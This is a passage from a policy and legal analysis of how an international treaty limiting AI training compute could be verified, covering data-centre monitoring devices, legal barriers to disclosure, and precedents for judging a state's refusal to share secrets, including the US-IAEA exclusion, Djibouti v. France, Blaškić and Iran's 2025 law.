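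| Neutral data centre abroad | Code and data in encrypted form | Showing them to foreign staff | Exporting them | Proposal |
| Sealed room on site | A verdict | Exporting code, weights and data | Giving the verifier's machines access; releasing the verdict | Proposal |
| Taps and recomputation | Hashes and verdicts | Sending users' messages abroad | Intercepting and keeping the messages | Recomputation tested; gateway on paper; pilot under way |

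### Every bit that leaves in the worked example

In the harder version of the worked example, the declared run uses 6 million of the site's 9 million chip-days. The state says the other 3 million went on answering chatbot customers, but they would be just enough for a second covered run at 40% utilisation. We assume that the site has taps and a sealed room, that the agreement fixes the format of every message, and that everything works as Cankaya intends.

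The state sends its declaration before the run starts. For 90 days the taps send exactly one hash a second, so that the number of hashes doesn't show how busy the site is. The developer keeps a private list of the answers it gave customers. At the end, the verifier sends random numbers into the room, and the computers there use them to pick ten answers from the list, weighted by the chip time claimed for each. The computers check that each answer went through the taps and repeat the calculation that produced it. They also add up how much chip time the whole list should have taken.

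| What leaves | Size | What a rival could learn |
|---|---|---|
| Site number, from up to 1,024 | 10 bits | Where the run is |
| Start date within the quarter | 7 bits | When it begins |
| Total chips at the site | 17 bits | The site's capacity |
| Chips in the run, in one of 16 bands | 4 bits | Its rough size |
| Length of the run, in one of 8 bands | 3 bits | Its rough end date |
| Covered run: yes | 1 bit | That it exceeds the threshold |
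| Hashes, one a second | 7,776,000 × 256, or about 2 billion bits | Nothing readable, if the data behind each hash are impossible to guess |
| A signature each day | 90 × 512 = 46,080 bits | Which device made the hashes |
| Ten answers genuine: yes or no | 1 bit | Whether the sample passed |
| Chip time explained: yes or no | 1 bit | Whether enough is missing for a second run |
| Alarm from sensors that look for hidden transmitters | 1 bit, if it sounds | That something may be wrong |
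| Device faults, with an agreed limit of five | Up to 5 bits | Possibly a secret, if someone has rigged the device |

The readable part is only 44 bits when nothing goes wrong. The most sensitive bits are in the declaration, which no device can shorten much. Inspectors would also see parts of the building when they install and examine the taps, so the site would still need managed access.

Ten checks are enough because a state would have to falsify a large share of the list to hide a second covered run. That run needs at least 1.2 million of the 3 million chip-days, so at least 39% of the chip time on the list would be false, and ten random picks would all miss it less than 1% of the time. With a false alarm rate of 1% per check, an honest state would fail in about one of every ten quarters, so the agreement has to allow a second sample.

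The chip-time sum is less secure. If the developer can serve its customers with half the chips that the verifier's formula assumes, 1.5 million chip-days are free for other uses, which could be enough. Scher and Thiergart thought this kind of accounting was moderately feasible and less than a year away, but Baker and colleagues list estimating a workload's best possible utilisation as an unsolved problem.

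The state could also exaggerate the size of the declared run and hide the second one inside it. The taps can't rule this out, because training sends little data out of the building. Taps on the internal network could, but that network carries far more data. The best-tested method can therefore help against a second run by confirming that chips said to be serving customers were doing so, but it can't confirm that a declared training run was as large as the state claims. Cankaya suggests starting with checks on how people use models and relying on audits of finished models until checks on training are ready.

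### Whether a yes or no is itself protected

Technical papers on these designs include little discussion of whether the verification result may legally be disclosed. The conclusions below are inferences from general rules, because none of the statutes or cases discussed so far deals with an AI verification device.

Under American law, whether a statement is classified depends on what it reveals. An answer that a machine derives from classified data isn't automatically classified, but it is if it restates a classified fact. Suppose the verifier asks whether the 30,000 chips at the military site completed a covered run. From a "no", China would learn that the American armed forces didn't train a very large model there that quarter, and officials may well classify that fact. Someone with the power to release the fact has to approve both possible answers before the device is switched on, because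 if the government would release a "no" but withhold a "yes", China could infer a "yes" from silence.

The rule is stricter for Restricted Data. The Trilateral Initiative's engineers had to set thresholds so low that a passing result revealed nothing secret. An AI agreement can copy this by testing whether a figure is above or below a limit far from the true value.

Export controls probably don't cover an answer such as "the run complied", since it doesn't help anyone develop or produce a controlled item, but they may well cover the equipment. A sealed room in Inner Mongolia would need a cluster that the US government trusts, perhaps with advanced American chips that need a licence for export to China. Extending Licence Exception GOV to the verifier would cover this equipment too.

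The Trade Secrets Act would apply if the Commerce Department sent the verdict, but probably not if the developer's own equipment did. A statute should authorise sending the verdict in either case, because a developer that fails a check will look for grounds to sue.

Taps, unlike written reports, could violate the federal Wiretap Act. The Act forbids intercepting the contents of electronic communications without consent or another exception, and a device that reads users' messages to hash them probably intercepts them, even if nobody sees the text. Congress would have to authorise the taps, or the company would need its users' consent.

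Less data would go abroad, but the operator would have to store more of it at home, because it must keep the original messages for as long as the verifier may ask for them. European data protection law gives people a right to have their data deleted in many cases, and a treaty duty to store every conversation for a year would conflict with that right unless a statute creates an exception.

China's Data Security Law defines data as any record of information, which seems to include a hash that nobody can read. A company would therefore be wise to get approval before it sends hashes to a foreign enforcement body. The Counter-Espionage Law also prohibits the unlawful possession or use of special espionage equipment, so staff who look after a foreign tap in a Chinese data centre could be at risk without written permission that names the device.

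Each device needs approval from both the host, which has to confirm that it can't leak information, and the verifier, which has to confirm that it reports accurately. In the United States, the host's approval would probably come from the company at a commercial site and from the responsible defence or intelligence agency at a military one. In China, the secrecy authorities would presumably have to agree for any classified site. The agreement should name these bodies and require new approval after every software change, since an update could make a safe device unsafe.

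### Whether any of this can work

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump on AI, said on Fox News in September 2026 that nobody could check whether China kept an AI commitment, whereas Soviet commitments on nuclear weapons could be checked. "In this case, we don't have trust and we can't verify," he said, according to the Associated Press's *A Global AI Safety Strategy Depends on Cooperation* (2026).

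Harack and colleagues agree with him about the present. In their Oxford University report, they rate rules on data centre computation as unverifiable if states introduced them today. They say such rules appear verifiable after a few years of serious effort, even on pessimistic assumptions, such as that developers can spread training over many small sites and that armies use the same chips. They think states could develop and install monitoring equipment outside the chips in as little as several months, but acknowledge many open questions about its cost and difficulty.

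That forecast is an expert judgement about systems that nobody had built at the time. The DiFR tests support one part of it, the checking of answers from fairly small models. The rest still depends on designs that Baker and colleagues warn a determined state could probably get around until research advances. Sacks is therefore right that no existing system could verify a training limit in China. But in his reported remarks he doesn't argue that engineers can't build one, and satellites can already help with some of the work, such as finding large data centres.

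Daley's test in War on the Rocks, which he calls filterability, is more demanding than either of them. To pass, a monitoring system must separate the sign of compliance from everything else it could reveal, and the inspected state must be able to check what the system collected, kept and passed on. A promise that inspectors will ignore what they don't need isn't enough. Daley writes that it "remains conjecture" whether anyone can meet this test for AI chips against a hostile state.

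In theory, the sealed room meets part of this test because the host sees every outgoing message. Daley also worries that individually harmless messages can together reveal sensitive information, as successive chip registers can, and that a rival can store the messages and analyse them later with better AI. Sending all verdicts on a fixed date would reveal less, but the verifier would still need the start dates in the declarations.

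Daley doubts that technology alone will end the argument, because better AI would help both a verifier to find violations and a spy to draw conclusions from the same data. He recalls that in 1963 the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year under a ban on nuclear tests, while the United States asked for seven. Both numbers reflected how much doubt each government would accept rather than a seismologist's calculation, and the treaty they signed that year left out underground tests. Under an AI agreement, governments would likewise have to decide how many missed violations and false alarms they will accept before engineers could finish a verification device.

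## Judging a refusal to disclose

A state may refuse to disclose a fact because disclosing it would help an enemy or reveal a breach, and it will probably give the same explanation in both cases. The verifier can't see the fact, so it has to judge the refusal by what the treaty lets the state withhold, how much the state could hide that way, what reasons it gives and what it offers instead.

### The American exclusion from nuclear inspections

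Article 1.b of the Additional Protocol that the United States signed with the IAEA in 1998 contains a national security exclusion. It applies whenever the United States decides that the protocol would give the agency access to "activities with direct national security significance", or to places or information connected with them.

*U.S.-IAEA Safeguards Agreement* (Powell, 2002) states that the United States has "sole discretion" over the exclusion. Secretary of State Colin Powell submitted this analysis of the protocol to the President, who then sent it to the Senate. The department whose activity is at stake makes the decision, subject only to the President's authority, and doesn't have to persuade the State Department or the IAEA.

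The exclusion also applies to private companies. Under a Defense Department purchasing rule, *National security exclusion*, when a contractor gives notice that it has to report work under the protocol, the programme manager carries out a security assessment. According to the U.S. Code, the United States does not declare what it excludes, so the IAEA doesn't get a list of the exclusions.

The IAEA can tolerate this because the United States, as a recognised nuclear-weapon state, does not break a promise when it keeps inspectors out of a weapons plant. Powell notes that the protocol contains no disarmament commitments and that the agency "knows and accepts" that some American nuclear material will stay undeclared. The United States accepted inspections mainly to show countries such as Germany and Japan that they would not be at a commercial disadvantage, and to help the agency develop methods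 for use elsewhere.

A country without nuclear weapons has no such right, because a site that inspectors can't see could itself violate the agreement. Under an AI agreement that limits training, the same would be true of an unseen site in any member country, including the United States and China.

### What an exclusion would cost under a compute limit

Suppose a state has 1,000,000 chips and excludes 5% of them. The time those chips need for a covered run is

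days = threshold ÷ (excluded chips × peak speed × utilisation × 86,400)

With 50,000 chips running at 10¹⁵ FLOP per second each and 40% utilisation, a run of 10²⁶ FLOP takes about 58 days. The state could complete six such runs a year without declaring anything. The table repeats the calculation for different excluded shares and thresholds.

| Excluded share | Chips | Time to 10²⁵ FLOP | Time to 10²⁶ FLOP | Time to 10²⁷ FLOP |
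|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 289 days | 8 years | 79 years |
| 0.5% | 5,000 | 58 days | 1.6 years | 16 years |
| 1% | 10,000 | 29 days | 289 days | 8 years |
| 5% | 50,000 | 6 days | 58 days | 1.6 years |
| 10% | 100,000 | 3 days | 29 days | 289 days |

Limiting an exclusion to a small number of chips can make a secret training run too slow to be worth much, though still possible. Chips and training methods improve quickly, so a developer has little reason to spend much more than a year on one run. If negotiators want a secret run of 10²⁶ FLOP to take at least a year, they should assume that the state runs the chips at their theoretical peak, because they can't check its utilisation. The limit is then about 3,200 excluded chips, or 0.3% of the million. At 40% utilisation, it would be about 7,900.

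The limit should be an absolute number, not a percentage. A 5% exclusion gives a state with 130,000 chips only 6,500, which would need well over a year to complete the run, but gives the state with a million chips enough to complete one every two months. Chips also get faster, so the text should express the limit as total computing speed, about 3 × 10¹⁸ FLOP per second in this case. Ten allied states that each exclude 3,200 chips could pool them to get 32,000, although training across several countries is harder than training at one site.

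Few defence ministries would be content with 3,200 chips. The state in the earlier examples has 30,000 at one military site. Allowing that many under the same one-year test would require raising the threshold almost tenfold, to about 10²⁷ FLOP.

Nobody can enforce such a limit under the American wording, because the verifier never learns how much the state has excluded. To enforce it, the state would have to declare the number of excluded chips, and the verifier would have to compare the national total with sales records. This comparison may not be accurate enough, since a 1% error in a count of a million chips is 10,000 chips, three times the limit. If the records are no more accurate than that, a very strict limit on exclusions gives little extra assurance, and the verifier should first improve the count.

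### Djibouti v. France

International courts have dealt with secrecy claims under treaties that allow such claims. In 1995 Bernard Borrel, a French judge, was found dead in Djibouti, where he worked, and both countries later investigated. On 3 November 2004 Djibouti asked for France's case file under a 1986 treaty on mutual assistance in criminal cases. Article 2(c) let a state refuse if it considered assistance likely to harm its sovereignty, security or other essential interests, but Article 17 required it to give reasons.

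The French investigating judge refused to disclose the file. According to a summary by IHRDA, a human rights institute in Africa, she did so because it contained declassified "defence secret" documents and witness statements from another case. France's letter to Djibouti of 6 June 2005 mentioned neither reason.

In 2008 the International Court of Justice held that the judge's reasons fell within the exception. It accepted that the treaty gave France wide discretion, but said France had to use it in good faith. The Court still found that France had breached Article 17 because the letter gave no reasons, according to its overview of *Certain Questions of Mutual Assistance in Criminal Matters (Djibouti v. France)*. Citing Article 2(c) alone would not have been enough. The Court said that a short explanation lets the refusing state show its good faith, and may let the other state change its request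 to avoid the problem.

The Court treated its finding in Djibouti's favour as a sufficient remedy and declined to order France to send the file, even with the sensitive pages removed. In *Declaration of Judge Keith*, one member of the Court also asked whether the French judge had considered matters outside the exception. A refusal based on both good and bad reasons is hard to judge from a short note.

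The duty to give reasons would carry over well to an AI agreement. A technical body without judges could enforce it, because anyone can see whether a letter contains an explanation, and the body wouldn't need to read any secrets. But the duty existed only because Article 17 created it, so the drafter has to write it into the agreement.

The Court's review of the reasons would work less well under an AI agreement. The Court mainly checked whether the reasons were of a permitted kind, and a cheating state can easily give "military security" as its reason. The case also took more than three and a half years from request to judgment, long enough for 50,000 excluded chips to complete 22 covered runs, one after another.

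### The Blaškić decision

The International Criminal Tribunal for the former Yugoslavia went much further. It was trying Tihomir Blaškić, a Bosnian Croat commander, for war crimes, and in January 1997 one of its judges ordered Croatia and its defence minister to hand over military documents. Croatia argued that each state decides for itself what its national security requires.

Croatia relied on the Corfu Channel case of 1949 to defend withholding documents from the Yugoslavia war crimes tribunal (ICTY) on security grounds. In that case, the International Court of Justice had asked Britain for naval orders and simply noted its refusal. ICTY's *Prosecutor v. Tihomir Blaskic* (1997) rejected the comparison because the rule behind the 1949 request was not mandatory, whereas the tribunal's statute required states to comply and made no exception for security. The appeal judges held that a blanket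 right to withhold documents could defeat the tribunal's purpose, since war crimes trials often depend on military records. They also said that laws in Australia and New Zealand letting officials refuse requests on security grounds did not seem fully consistent with the statute.

The judges also limited what the tribunal could demand. A request had to be for specific documents and include the reasons they mattered. It couldn't require excessive work and had to allow enough time to comply. The tribunal couldn't punish a state or give orders to its officials, so the judges quashed the order against the minister.

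For documents that were relevant but sensitive, they suggested a procedure:

1. The tribunal considers whether the state has cooperated in good faith so far.
2. One judge reads the documents in a closed hearing, without the other party and without a transcript. The state supplies certified translations, so that the tribunal's translators don't see the papers.
3. The judge returns anything irrelevant, and anything whose sensitivity outweighs its relevance. The state may black out parts of the rest if a senior official explains why in a signed statement.
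4. In exceptional cases, a state acting in good faith may keep back one or two documents of little relevance. The responsible minister must sign a statement that he has personally examined them, describe them briefly and explain why they matter little to the trial and why the state wants to withhold them.
5. If the judge isn't satisfied, the tribunal can find that the state has failed to comply and report this to the UN Security Council.

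The judges disagreed about the second step. According to IWPR, which reported on the trials, four preferred a single reader, while Adolphus Karibi-Whyte wanted the whole trial chamber to see the documents. One reader is less likely to leak a secret, but nobody can correct that reader's mistakes.

The verifier of an AI agreement could copy most of this procedure without judges. The agreement could name a few reviewers whom all members accept, and each dispute would go to one of them or to a panel of three. The reviewers would need technical skill as well as discretion, because a forged utilisation log may look genuine to a lawyer. They would also need to take their own measurements at the site, since the state chooses which documents to show them.

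The fourth step would rarely help an AI verifier. One order from 1993 may not matter to a trial, but any site with enough chips for a covered run matters to a compute limit. A minister could properly use this step to withhold a floor plan, but not the number of chips.

The tribunal's authority is the hardest part to copy. It came from the Security Council, which used its power to bind every UN member, whereas a treaty body has only the powers its members give it. *International Criminal Tribunals and State Sources of Proof* (2004) points out that states kept more protection for their secrets when they later negotiated the Rome treaty for a permanent criminal court. Governments writing an AI agreement would probably do the same.

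Reporting to the Security Council was a weak sanction. The tribunal had done so five times by October 1997, and according to the ICTY judgment, the Council normally responded with a statement. In an AI dispute, China or the United States could veto any stronger measure against itself.

In the 1949 case, the Court drew no conclusion from Britain's silence about the naval orders. But it said that a state which can't collect evidence on another's territory may rely more freely on indirect evidence, provided that the facts fit together and point to only one conclusion. A verifier without access is in a similar position, so a refusal combined with chip purchases, a new power line and heat from the cooling plant is much stronger evidence than a refusal alone.

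### Iran's 2025 law

Iran has no right to exclude nuclear sites. It is a non-nuclear-weapon state, and its safeguards agreement with the IAEA has been in force since 1974. On 12 June 2025 the agency's board found that Iran was not complying with the agreement. Israel began bombing Iranian nuclear facilities the next day, and the United States joined the attacks on 22 June. The IAEA stopped its inspections immediately and later withdrew its inspectors for their safety.

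On 25 June, the day after the fighting stopped, Iran's parliament passed a law requiring the government to "immediately suspend all cooperation" with the International Atomic Energy Agency, according to the text quoted by The Washington Times (2025). The law lets inspectors visit enrichment sites only with approval from Iran's Supreme National Security Council. IRNA's *President Pezeshkian enforces law to suspend cooperation with U.N. nuclear watchdog* (2025) reports that 221 members voted for it. President Masoud Pezeshkian signed it on 2 July.

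The suspension lasts until two conditions set by Iran are met. The first, according to Jago News 24, is full security for nuclear sites and scientists, which the council must confirm. Other reports described the second as respect for Iran's right to enrich uranium. Hürriyet Daily News' *Iran suspends cooperation with UN nuclear watchdog* notes that the text specified no concrete steps, which left the government a lot of freedom.

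Iran didn't claim that the law ended its treaty duties. Foreign minister Abbas Araghchi said on 3 July that the country remained committed to the Non-Proliferation Treaty and the safeguards agreement, according to The Irish Times' *Iran committed to Non-Proliferation Treaty, says foreign minister* (2025). He said cooperation would go through the council for "obvious safety and security reasons".

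The agency replied that Iran couldn't suspend the agreement under any circumstances. In September its director general, Rafael Grossi, told the board that national law may create duties within a country but not for the agency (IAEA, 2025). This matches the Vienna Convention's rule that a state can't use its own law to justify breaking a treaty.

Grossi also offered to discuss new inspection methods that took account of Iran's security concerns. Iran had proposed that the agency request each inspection of an undamaged site separately. Iran would report on the bombed sites within a month of an agreement on new arrangements, and negotiate access after that (IAEA, *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran*, 2025).

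#### What the inspectors lost

After 13 June the agency received no accounts of nuclear material and no updated design information, and by early September it had visited only the Bushehr power plant. It estimated that on the day of the first attack Iran had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60%, which is close to weapons grade. Inspectors normally aim to check such material every month.

Iran had announced another enrichment plant at Isfahan on 12 June. The attacks prevented the first inspection, and the agency didn't know exactly where the plant was or whether it contained uranium.

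On 9 September Grossi and Araghchi agreed in Cairo on steps towards new inspections, and Iran allowed several at undamaged sites. But Britain, France and Germany restored UN sanctions that month, and Iran declared the deal void without formally telling the agency, according to Arms Control Association's *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran*. On 11 November Iran wrote that any cooperation depended on the council's decision. By then the agency had carried out 11 inspections since late August, according to a second report with the same title, *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (November 2025). Inspections were therefore still possible under the law, but the council could veto each one.

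The situation was worse a year later. A new war had begun on 28 February 2026, with more strikes on nuclear facilities. In October Grossi told the Security Council that access was "Iran's legal obligation", according to Al-Monitor's *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant access* (2026). On 13 November he made a much more modest request for "incremental steps", according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*.

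At the board's meeting on 19 November, he said that inspectors had visited only Bushehr in the last quarter. Nobody outside Iran could say where the uranium was. *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites* (Murphy, 2026) reports that the United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling" and said that no technical obstacle prevented access to the bombed sites. *Iran rejects unlimited IAEA inspections amid continued military threats* (2026), from the state broadcaster Press TV, reports that Iran's ambassador, Reza Najafi, replied that blaming his country reversed cause and effect.

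#### Whether the refusal was genuine

Iran's security concern is real, because two countries had bombed its sites and a report giving the uranium's new location could help them attack again. The law also didn't cause the first loss of access, because the agency had already withdrawn its inspectors.

The refusal still covered much more than that concern required. At first it applied to all cooperation, including accounts from undamaged laboratories whose addresses the agency already knew. It also depended partly on enrichment rights, which have nothing to do with protecting inspectors or buildings. Iran may have been hiding a breach, protecting the uranium from attack, keeping something to bargain with, or some combination of these, and the evidence doesn't show which motive was strongest. Libnanews' *Iran* (2026) rightly adds that failing to verify material doesn't prove that a country has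 diverted it.

The lesson for an AI agreement is to deal with the fear of attack before a crisis. India and Pakistan have exchanged lists of their nuclear facilities every January since 1992, under an agreement not to attack them. Parties to an AI agreement could make the same promise about declared data centres. They might break it in a war, but without it a state has a much better excuse for hiding its data centres.

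### Warning signs

None of the signs below proves a breach, because an honest but secretive government can show all of them.

| Warning sign | Possible innocent explanation | What the verifier can ask |
|---|---|---|
| The claim covers a whole site or programme | Harmless facts would reveal a secret in combination | Which combination does the harm, and can you report the rest? |
| The state classified the fact after the verifier asked | Nobody had considered it before, or the threat has changed | Who classified it, when and under which rule? |
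| The state offers no alternative | Its officials lack the authority or equipment | Which of these three checks would you accept? |
| The state has told investors or another government the same thing | A different office made that decision | What makes this recipient more dangerous? |
| Other states with similar laws report the item | This state faces a greater threat | What would have to change before you could report it? |

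The last sign was useful in the audit dispute with China, because the American regulator had reached agreements with more than 20 other authorities despite similar legal obstacles.

Executive Order 13526, which governs classification in the United States, forbids officials to classify information in order to conceal a violation of law. It also limits late classification. Once someone has requested a document under the Freedom of Information Act, an agency can newly classify it only after reviewing that document individually, with the involvement of the agency's head, deputy head or another senior official. An AI agreement could require the same review before a state classifies anything the verifier has asked about. The weakness is that the state's own officials would apply the rule.

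Two warning signs are a good reason to investigate a refusal, but not to announce that a state has cheated. Suppose, using invented figures, that 5% of refusals hide a breach, and that states make a blanket claim in 60% of those refusals and 20% of honest ones. A blanket claim then raises the chance of a breach from 5% to about 14%. If the state also offers no alternative, and this sign is equally informative and independent of the first, the chance rises to about 32%. In practice the signs probably aren't independent, because a secretive army will often show both.

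### What the verifier can do

The verifier can start with mild responses and escalate, but its deadlines should depend on how many chips the refusal covers. At their theoretical peak, 50,000 chips could finish a covered run in 23 days, so the 60 days that the sample treaty clause allowed for agreeing on another check is too long for a site of this size. The verifier might give the state three days to explain its refusal and ten to offer another check, with a closed review finished by the twentieth day.

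A state that refuses to disclose an item should give its reasons. It should name the item, the law, the official who decided and the kind of harm it fears, and say when the claim will expire. A minister's signature, as in Blaškić, gives a named person something to lose if the statement is false. Giving reasons takes little effort and reveals little, but reasons are also easy to invent. They are most useful later, when the verifier can compare them with what the state said about another site.

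**Substitute evidence.** The state could accept one of the technical checks described earlier or, more simply, switch off the disputed chips until the two sides agree. The 50,000 chips draw about 35 megawatts, so outside measurements of power and heat could show whether most of them are idle. But an army that needs its chips won't switch them off, and a cheating state will offer a check it knows how to defeat. The verifier should therefore choose the check from a list the members agreed on beforehand.

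In a closed review, a reviewer looks at the secret and reports only whether the state's claim to secrecy is justified. This works if the state cooperates, but a state with something to hide can refuse the review too. The treaty text on the *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* website goes further. It lets a majority of the Executive Council order an inspection, and the state must open the site within 24 hours. That is too little time to move 50,000 chips but enough to wipe logs or try to smuggle a model out on a disk, so officials may search people and vehicles leaving the site.

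The inspected state and the requesting state must both approve the inspectors. The text provides for lists of approved inspectors, but these would stop a state from rejecting one team after another only if it can't withdraw names after the request. A more basic weakness is that an inspection happens only if a state requests it. Andersson Sundén and colleagues found that states have tended not to request such inspections when the suspected country has a powerful protector. States would probably be just as reluctant to request inspections of China or the United States, which are powerful themselves.

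**A finding of "unable to verify".** If none of this works, the verifier should be free to report that it can't tell. For example, the IAEA's board found in June 2025 that the agency couldn't verify that Iran had not diverted nuclear material. A verifier can honestly report this without proof of cheating. But if it does so every quarter for years and nothing happens, governments will stop taking the finding seriously. The agreement should therefore attach a modest automatic consequence to the finding, such as the sample clause's rule on unexplained chips.

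The other members can respond to a refusal with a matching suspension, withholding the same information, as the United States did after Russia suspended New START. This is fair, and it may lead an honest state that values the reports to reconsider. The suspension should apply item by item, so that a dispute about one military site doesn't also end the advance notices of training runs.

Suspension punishes a cheating state least, because that state wanted fewer checks anyway. Members that still comply also lose information, and the data that companies were lawfully reporting may no longer be useful. If two governments each respond to the other by withholding a little more, they can lose the agreement even though neither trained a forbidden model.
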